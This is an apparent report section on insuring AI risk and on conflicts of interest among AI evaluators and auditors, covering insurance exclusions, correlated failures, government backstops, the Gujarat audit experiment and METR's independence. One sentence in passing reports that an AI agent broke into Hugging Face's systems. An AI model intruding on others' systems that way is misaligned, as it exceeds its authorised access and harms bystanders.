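The Geneva Association's report includes a table that matches 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of insurance. CSIS counts the 112 combinations and finds cover available in 13, limited in 9, and excluded in 90 unless the customer buys an addition. It presents this as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI, but the table is adapted from a 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Aon, which predates the new exclusions. Many of the 90 gaps would also exist without AI, since nobody expects employment insurance to pay for patent infringement. A business needs only one policy that covers each loss, and for several losses there was one:

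| Loss involving AI | Where a business could find cover |
|---|---|
| Injury or damage to physical property | Product liability or general liability insurance |
| Privacy and security breaches | Standalone cyber insurance |
| Discrimination by a hiring tool | Employment practices insurance |
| Patent infringement | Specialist intellectual property insurance |
| Loss of financial assets | A separate crime policy |

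Some other losses were excluded everywhere, and even where cover exists, the wording may not fit an AI agent that acts on its own. CSIS reports that corporate security chiefs have been advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for losses caused by a rogue agent. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that they already had cover for generative AI, but some of them may be wrong.

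A few insurers now offer cover that names AI. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the model falls below it. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million for false statements, poor performance and breaches of regulations, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AXA XL has added generative AI to its cyber insurance, but mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models, so it may not help a business that just uses ChatGPT. According to TechInformed, a 2026 Aon report found that insurers were mostly changing policy wording and adding selective products instead of creating a broad new class of insurance.

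CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. The next month, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy, which fits their prediction. A $50 million limit may also be plenty for the hospital's agent, though it is tiny for a company that makes a frontier model.

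### How little cover frontier companies have

OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover the makers of frontier models. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a *captive*, an insurance company owned by its customer. A captive may have tax advantages, but it provides no outside check, because the company would be deciding whether to insure itself.

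CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. This may be true of a small vendor whose customers demand proof of insurance, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models while facing claims far larger than their known coverage. Refusing coverage gives insurers little leverage over a company that can raise billions of dollars from investors.

Frontier companies also use contracts to pass losses on to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to a customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its rivals offer comparable terms. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year for a model can recover at most $200,000 if the model causes a $3 million loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and others make an exception for intellectual property claims, which they promise to cover. For other harms, such as injury or discrimination,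 the limit leaves most of the cost with the customer, who has the least influence over how the model was trained.

A bystander hasn't signed such a contract, so the limit doesn't apply to them. But if an AI agent breaks into a bystander's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, the bystander may have to sue to get any compensation, and courts have barely begun to decide when an AI company is at fault. An insurer that doesn't expect to pay for harm to bystanders has no reason to charge for it. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore told a California policy group that insurance without liability probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others.

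### When one failure hits every customer

Insurance works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year differs from the average) is

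√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims, or about $10 million

Total claims will almost never exceed $130 million, three standard deviations above the average, so the insurer can plan to cover them with $140 million in premiums.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a defect in it that would hit everyone at once. Each customer still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

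| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $1 billion |
| Most likely result | Around 100 claims | No claims |
| Very bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |

With premiums of $140 million a year, the insurer would need to save for 71 years to pay for the disaster. It would get little warning from its own records, since there is a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Selling more policies would increase the insurer's loss when the disaster happened.

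Even a small shared risk can largely determine how much money an insurer must keep in reserve. Suppose a tenth of each customer's risk comes from the shared model and the rest is independent. The shared model then creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. That accounts for only $10 million of the $100 million the insurer expects to pay, but it raises the standard deviation of total losses to over $300 million.

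AI customers depend on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. If the 10,000 customers were split evenly among three companies whose models failed independently, one failure would cost about $3.3 billion rather than $10 billion, still far more than the premiums.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem that AI creates for insurers. But the example exaggerates the dependence, because each supplier offers several models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues note that most developers of AI applications keep another supplier's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when the main model goes offline, but much less when that model gives wrong answers that nobody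 notices. A court ruling that widens liability can also cause correlated losses without any technical failure, because it may apply to thousands of customers.

For now, insurers keep coverage limits low and exclude failures of the underlying model. This exclusion protects insurers but makes insurance much less useful for overseeing frontier companies. An insurer covering a hospital's AI agent, for example, will check how the hospital set up the agent because it has to pay for setup failures, but it has little reason to examine the frontier model. After an accident, it may also be hard to tell whether the hospital's setup or the model caused the failure. Trout and colleagues point out that such exclusions are unenforceable without detailed logs.

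### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million, because it goes bankrupt after the first $50 billion. A safeguard that removed the danger for $200 million a year would therefore lose money for the company's shareholders, even though it would prevent five times its cost in expected damage.

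Ordinary insurance does little to change this. An insurer whose policy is capped at $300 million pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about cover disasters costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but expect almost no private cover above $50 billion.

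An essay in Noema argues that liability for the harm itself can't control uninsurable risks. It proposes punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation. A court might impose them after a smaller accident, while the company can still pay, because the company had risked a much worse one. This would help only if a smaller accident came first and someone sued over it.

### Fire codes, crash tests and cyberattacks

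Optimists about insurance draw their best evidence from older technologies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist begin *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. American fire insurers later founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still drafts model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a government adopts them, but states and cities nearly always do, partly because insurers grade how well each community enforces its building rules.

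Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the difference to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. The ratings let buyers compare the safety of cars before an accident, so manufacturers have a reason to make safer cars even if insurance discounts are small.

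Insurers have also helped improve safety by sharing information. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anesthesiologists set up a project that collects confidential claims data to identify safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for those who adopted these practices. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though medicine was improving in other ways too, so the insurers' efforts don't explain the whole decline.

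Nuclear insurers estimated risk well without much data. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers put serious reactor accidents at about one per 400 years of operation, while a government study put them at one per 20,000. Later research found that the insurers were roughly right. However, they had engineers who inspected the plants, and a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI agent.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance is a better guide to AI insurance, and find that it did little to reduce customers' risks. Insurers lacked data because companies hid attacks to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were poor predictors of future ones. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded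 by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also had trouble observing safeguards. They relied on questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a customer had set up its defenses properly, and based most premiums on revenue and industry. A company that spent money on security might therefore get no discount. Insurers could have inspected customers better, but they feared that intrusive inspections would send customers to a competitor. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had failed, in case the information came up in court, so the insurer couldn't learn what had worked.

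Trout and colleagues reply that some cyber insurers do much better than others. The best quarter consistently pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims, and the gap between the best and worst grew during the ransomware surge. In a German survey, losses over four years rose by about 70% among insured businesses and about 250% in the whole economy.

This is encouraging but doesn't prove that insurers made anyone safer. An insurer can also limit its losses by picking careful customers, charging more or covering less, and the German firms that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Better evidence comes from multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard in the 2010s. Insurers are good at spreading this kind of safeguard because it is cheap,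 clearly useful and fairly easy to check.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case for frontier AI. They accept that insurers may handle self-driving cars well, since crashes are visible and frequent. The hospital's agent falls in between, because patients will complain about missed appointments but may never learn that bad advice came from an AI. The worst dangers from a frontier model are rare, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and attackers adapt. An insurer would have all the problems of cyber insurance, with even less data.

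Both sides want more reporting of accidents. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their data and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. They admit that insurers have often preferred to keep data from competitors and have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments wasted about 20 years waiting for cyber insurers to collect the data themselves. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to obtain third-party audits, according to CSIS.

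### Compulsory insurance and government backstops

Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, as Massachusetts became the first state to do with drivers in 1927. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms, under which a company must pay even if it wasn't careless.

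If insurance were compulsory, a frontier AI company that nobody would insure could not operate, so an insurer's refusal would be a real threat. The company would also pay in advance, through premiums, for damage beyond its own means, up to the required amount of coverage. Workplace safety offers an encouraging precedent. After the law clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory, American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, partly because of insurers' inspections.

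Requiring companies to buy insurance doesn't enable insurers to measure the risk. Companies would look for the cheapest policy with the fewest questions, and insurers competing for their business would face the same pressure that cyber insurers did. If the required cover were high enough to pay for a catastrophe, insurers might all refuse to sell it, and the requirement would then effectively ban frontier AI.

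A *backstop* is a government agreement to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. The United States created one for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when insurers alone would not cover reactors. Each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute, with the government as the backstop. CSIS prefers this design for AI and cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million in private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

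The shared layer of insurance gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it might have to pay for their accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer gave discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier AI companies could also form a joint insurer. The companies could do this without a new law, but each would have to agree to let competitors judge its safety, and the nuclear operators already had a strict government regulator.

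The government's layer has the opposite effect. If an AI disaster cost $100 billion and the industry fund held $20 billion, taxpayers would pay nearly $80 billion, and companies would have little reason to prevent the worst part of the damage. The United States created a backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to withdraw and construction projects to stall. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues warn that this program is in practice a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. A government could counter this by charging for the guarantee or requiring safety measures in return, but then it would have to judge the risk itself.

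It would also have to define an AI disaster. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator. A faulty AI model could cause small losses in thousands of businesses around the world, and lawyers could argue for years over whether those losses had a single cause. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion in losses, and they did not settle until January 2024.

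The United States has neither compulsory insurance nor a government backstop for AI. Both require legislation, so insurers and evaluators can't create them by agreement with AI companies.

### China's use of insurance to speed adoption

China treats insurance partly as a way to get businesses to adopt new technology. On 2 March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. They call for specialized policies and a national system of reserves to support them, starting in three regions that include Beijing and Shanghai. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's copyright, used their likeness or damaged their reputation.

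CSIS contrasts this with American regulators who approve one exclusion after another. It reports that Chinese technology insurance premiums grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. The 44% figure covers many technologies besides AI, and premium growth does not measure whether customers became safer. More cover could give Chinese insurers the claims data that insurers elsewhere lack. But if the state's reserves absorb the losses, insurers will have less reason to turn away careless customers.

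## Who chooses and pays the overseer

An insurer that inspects a customer is protecting its own money. Most other private overseers are in a more awkward position because the company they check chooses them, pays them, and can replace them the following year. Researchers call this arrangement *auditee pays*.

Suppose an auditor in this position finds a serious problem. It can report the problem plainly or soften the report, which need not involve lying. It might describe a skipped safety test as a gap in the paperwork, for example, or move an alarming result to an appendix. An auditor that cared only about money would soften the report whenever

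chance of losing the client × future fees > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an auditor expects $2 million in future fees from a client, and an honest report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. An honest report then costs the auditor $1 million on average. If someone discovers that the auditor softened a report, the auditor loses $10 million through fines, lawsuits and lost business from other clients. The chance of discovery is 5%, so softening the report costs $500,000 on average, which is $500,000 less than reporting honestly.

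Each reform changes a different part of the calculation:

| Reform | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of softening | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% × $2m = $1m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | Softening, by $0.5m |
| A shared fund pays, but the company still chooses | 50% × $2m = $1m | $0.5m | Softening, by $0.5m |
| Someone else assigns the auditor | 0% × $2m = $0 | $0.5m | Honesty, by $0.5m |
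| Rotation leaves only $800,000 in future fees | 50% × $0.8m = $0.4m | $0.5m | Honesty, by $0.1m |
| Rechecks raise the chance of detection to 20% | $1m | 20% × $10m = $2m | Honesty, by $1m |
| The penalty doubles | $1m | 5% × $20m = $1m | Neither |

A shared fund doesn't help by itself, because the auditor still loses the work if the company picks someone else. A bad AI audit is probably hard to detect, because much of the evidence is confidential and readers may see only a redacted report. The penalty is also hard to raise, because a nonprofit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay $10 million and mainly risks its reputation.

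Many auditors would refuse to soften a report even if doing so were in their financial interest. But honest auditors differ in how strict they are, and companies can hire the lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues also warn that the bias can be unconscious. They fear that auditors competing for AI companies' contracts would become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

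### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant hired and paid. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

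Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
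- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end, engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates in the smoke, the two sets of readings were very different:

| Share of plants | According to auditors | According to rechecks |
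|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system tended to report readings slightly under the limit, where they looked legal but not suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

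Plants under the new system then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is a reason to care about an AI evaluator's contract even if everyone involved seems trustworthy.

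The experiment can't establish which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a generous fee without rechecks leaves the auditor free to take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some separate evidence that they helped. But the researchers did not randomize when the bonuses began, so something else could have caused the jump.

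Frontier AI would be a harder case. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again a week or two later with the same equipment, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether an AI company responds to alarms quickly enough. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. About one in ten had its utilities cut off in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report.

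### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Bond ratings in the 1970s give some idea of what happens when only the payer changes. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Moody's ratings are therefore a benchmark for how S&P might have rated bonds had it not switched.

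Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where S&P's conflict of interest was larger, on bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

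The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The distortion was much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because investors could eventually see which companies failed to pay. The comparison doesn't prove that the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before, but it is unlikely that S&P had been too strict only with the bonds that gave it the most reason to be lenient.

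The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings, concluding that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even around the 2008 crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities defaulted more often over the following ten years than higher-rated ones. This is fair evidence that the ratings had some value, but it doesn't answer the charge that they were inflated, because an agency could rank every bond correctly and still rate all of them too highly.

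Investors can distort ratings too. Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, according to *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020). Some investors wanted better ratings so they could hold these bonds without setting aside the extra capital that regulators require for riskier ones. Similarly, a hospital that has already decided to buy an AI agent may hire an auditor just to get a document that justifies the purchase.

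Owners are another source of bias. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the years 2001 to 2010, when two investment firms held about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to companies in which the two firms had important investments. The gap was wider where the firms had invested more or for longer.

### How AI overseers get their money

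METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations. But its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use. Gyges objects that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an evaluator who takes them isn't independent. However, METR mostly needs the tokens to test the companies' own products, so they would be an odd bribe. METR's dependence on the companies for access to their models is more serious.

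METR lists 15 published model evaluations, only three of which it did without the developer's involvement. All three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR needs the developer's permission to evaluate an unreleased Claude or GPT model. It therefore depends on future access the way a paid auditor depends on future fees. Access may matter more to it than money, because donors support METR partly for work that nobody else can do. Brundage and colleagues, who include several METR staff, acknowledge that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a company to withdraw access.

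One good sign is that METR publicly contradicted the impression Anthropic's August risk report gave about the speed of the company's research, and six METR staff still got desks at Anthropic two months later. But outsiders can't know whether METR was gentler about something they never saw.

Accenture's arrangement is a clearer case of the auditee paying. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or the government. Neither source of funding exists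 yet.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably financially independent, because it is big enough to survive the loss of one client. Its operational independence is less clear, because its staff rely on Anthropic's product and a damning report could embarrass Accenture in front of its own customers. But a heavy user also has an unusually good reason to want to know if the tool is unsafe.

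AVERI has less to fear from AI companies because it doesn't carry out audits itself. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million toward a $13 million goal, enough for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but not executives. AIUC and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, are also donors, and both would benefit if AVERI persuaded people that AI needs outside checks. This could bias AVERI toward recommending more auditing than necessary, which is a different problem from going easy on an AI company.

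AIUC has mixed incentives because it both certifies agents and insures them. A lenient standard would attract more vendors, but if AIUC has to pay when an insured agent fails, it also has a reason to be strict. This is the main attraction of combining the two businesses. The incentive to be strict would be weaker if other insurers bore most of the losses and AIUC earned a commission, and it doesn't apply to a certified vendor that buys no insurance.

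### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

The complaint against METR concerns social ties as well as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw. Accountants generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with, and any such history between their bosses and the client's bosses also matters.

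Gyges then traces METR's recent funding, which includes $10 million from a program of the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The program got its funds from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects everyone understood the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it.

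This chain of connections is much weaker evidence than the Moody's study, which measured actual favoritism. Nobody has found that METR treats Anthropic better than it treats OpenAI, but that is not very reassuring, because METR's evaluations are too few and too varied for the kind of comparison that Kedia and colleagues ran on bonds.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. The forum's twelve members share many funders and people. For example, Rajiv Dattani, the AIUC co-founder who used to help run METR, still sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

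AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard's employment check misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it. The standard is also lenient about family and friends, and it doesn't require disclosure of the stakes an evaluator's donors hold in AI companies. The job offer seems the worst of these gaps, because an evaluator whose salary might quadruple if the company likes them has more at stake personally than their employer does.

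One objection is that almost nobody outside this circle can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist evaluators, including those in government, probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Anthropic told a US government agency that skilled red-teamers worked in private AI labs, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*. AI companies also hire away many of the people who learn the job elsewhere.

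This justifies not banning everyone who has ever worked at an AI company or has friends there, but it doesn't justify letting someone evaluate a close friend's team or negotiate for a job with the company they are evaluating. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. If a cooling-off period applied only to the former employer, someone who left OpenAI could evaluate Anthropic straight away, and the field would lose very little expertise.

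### Letting an insurer or customer hire the auditor

Several American proposals would have the government license *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that would check AI companies against publicly set safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters think that private verifiers would understand the technology better than officials do and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

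The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, in most of these schemes, the AI company would choose and pay its verifier. The bills it criticizes include the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not shield them completely.

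Verifiers do compete to please whoever hires them, and a developer with a launch date may value speed and leniency more than rigor. But the risk of losing a license gives them a financial reason to report honestly. Suppose a verifier expects $30 million in future fees from all its clients and would lose its license if anyone caught it softening a report. Together with the original $10 million penalty, it would have $40 million at stake. A 5% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $2 million, twice the $1 million that honesty would cost. This works only if the government actually revokes licenses, and each revocation would leave several AI companies without a verifier.

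The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that hires an auditor has no reason to drop the auditor for finding a problem. Insurers can already hire auditors to examine any customer that wants cover, but frontier companies have so little cover that an insurer would have little reason to pay for a deep audit.

Customers could hire the auditor instead. A single hospital couldn't afford it, but a group of banks or hospital chains might share the cost. The group would still need the AI company's permission to see anything confidential. Customers also don't represent everyone the product could harm. They would want to know whether it gives wrong answers to their staff, but might care much less whether it helps a stranger build a weapon.

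### What companies could agree to without a law

Rotating assessors is the easiest reform to put in a contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends both rotation, to stop assessors from growing dependent on one company, and a protected channel for reporting interference. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest. An auditor about to be replaced can still want its next client to see it as lenient. Frequent changes would also waste scarce expertise, since a new evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work.

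A fixed contract of several years, with payment in advance and no right to dismiss the evaluator over its findings, would probably do more good. The evaluator would have time to learn, and the company couldn't punish it until the contract ended. To help an evaluator like METR, the contract would have to guarantee access as well as fees.

Companies could also agree to have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests and reread the records behind its main conclusions. The first evaluator would not know in advance what will be rechecked. This requires saving the tested version of the model. Rechecking works better for test results, which the second evaluator can reproduce, than for judgments about how the company is run.

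Shared funding with random assignment is more ambitious, but the companies could afford it. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million, which would be enough for demanding audits of all six, based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues. For comparison, Anthropic alone plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. The fund's managers would need to be independent too, because a board of AI executives could choose lenient auditors.

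Such a fund could help even if companies were free to leave. In the original example, suppose four auditors share the fund's work equally. If a company quits after a bad report, each auditor loses only a quarter of the $2 million, or $500,000. With a 50% chance of that happening, the auditor who wrote the report has an expected loss of $250,000. This is half the expected cost of softening the report, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly.

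The company still has to admit whichever auditor it draws, and with so few qualified evaluators it would often have a plausible objection, such as poor security or ties to a rival. Refusals would be harder to abuse if the only accepted grounds were a conflict of interest or a failed security check, and if every refusal were published. The agreement couldn't stop a company from leaving it. In Gujarat, plants risked closure and the loss of water and electricity if they didn't submit a required audit. Even so, roughly three in ten submitted nothing in a given year, though some of these had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

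## Who holds private overseers to account

Even a completely independent overseer can make mistakes. If it misses a dangerous ability in a model, members of the public may be hurt, and if it reports a danger that doesn't exist, a company may lose months of sales. Evaluators such as METR answer to their boards, their donors and the companies that give them access to models, none of which represents the people who may be hurt.

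Two California laws signed in September 2026 will add some checks, but most will not take effect before 2028. For now, the firms that certify management systems face much more scrutiny than the evaluators who study the most dangerous models.

| Possible check | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Frontier evaluators such as METR | What the California laws add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Yes, from a body such as ANAB | None | Optional state designation; compulsory registration for some audits |
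| Inspection of files by a higher body | Yes, by the accreditation body | None | Investigation of alleged violations |
| Published methods | The standard is on sale, but audit reports are private | Often, by choice | Yearly summaries from designated verifiers |
| Appeal | Certifiers must have an appeals and complaints process | Whatever the contract allows | A public channel for reporting misconduct |
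| Loss of license | The accreditation body can withdraw its approval | No license to lose | Removal from the register, or loss of designation |

Accreditation shows only that a certifier is competent at a particular job. ANAB's approval means that Schellman can check whether a company runs its risk management system properly, not that it could find a hidden ability in a frontier model.

When evaluators publish their methods, other researchers can look for mistakes. METR's November study of Anthropic made this easier by showing how its estimate changed under different assumptions. But evaluators can't publish every test, because developers could train their models to pass the published ones.

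A company under review usually sees a draft of the evaluation and can object to it. A customer who thinks the evaluator was too lenient can do little except criticize it in public, as Gyges did with METR.

### Suing an overseer

Someone who relied on a careless report might sue, but American courts have long been wary of such claims. In a case decided by New York's highest court in 1931, a lender had relied on accounts certified by the accountants Touche, Niven, and the borrower turned out to be insolvent. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that ordinary carelessness did not make the accountants liable to a lender that hadn't hired them. Otherwise, he reasoned, one slip could expose them to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Many states have since let some outsiders sue, typically those the auditor knew would rely on its work.

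Courts have sometimes been tougher on organizations that issue seals of approval. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a shopper to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The publisher had not sold her the shoes, but it had endorsed them to reassure shoppers.

An AIUC-1 certificate resembles the seal, because its purpose is to reassure buyers. A METR report that anyone can download for free is closer to Cardozo's case, especially when METR states what it couldn't check. A bystander, such as someone whose computer an AI agent broke into, would have a harder time bringing a claim over either, because they probably never relied on it.

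If evaluators were fully liable, a nonprofit that could be ruined by one mistake would be wise to stay away from the riskiest models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to license verifiers of frontier AI, would instead give licensed verifiers broad immunity from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business whose property was destroyed in such a catastrophe could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied.

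With immunity, the main threat to a verifier is losing its license. For a verifier with $30 million in future fees, a 5% chance of losing the license means an expected loss of $1.5 million, more than the $1 million it would lose by reporting honestly in the earlier example. If the government revoked the license only half the time it caught a softened report, the expected loss would drop to $750,000 and the verifier would profit from softening its reports.

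### How the United States inspects financial auditors

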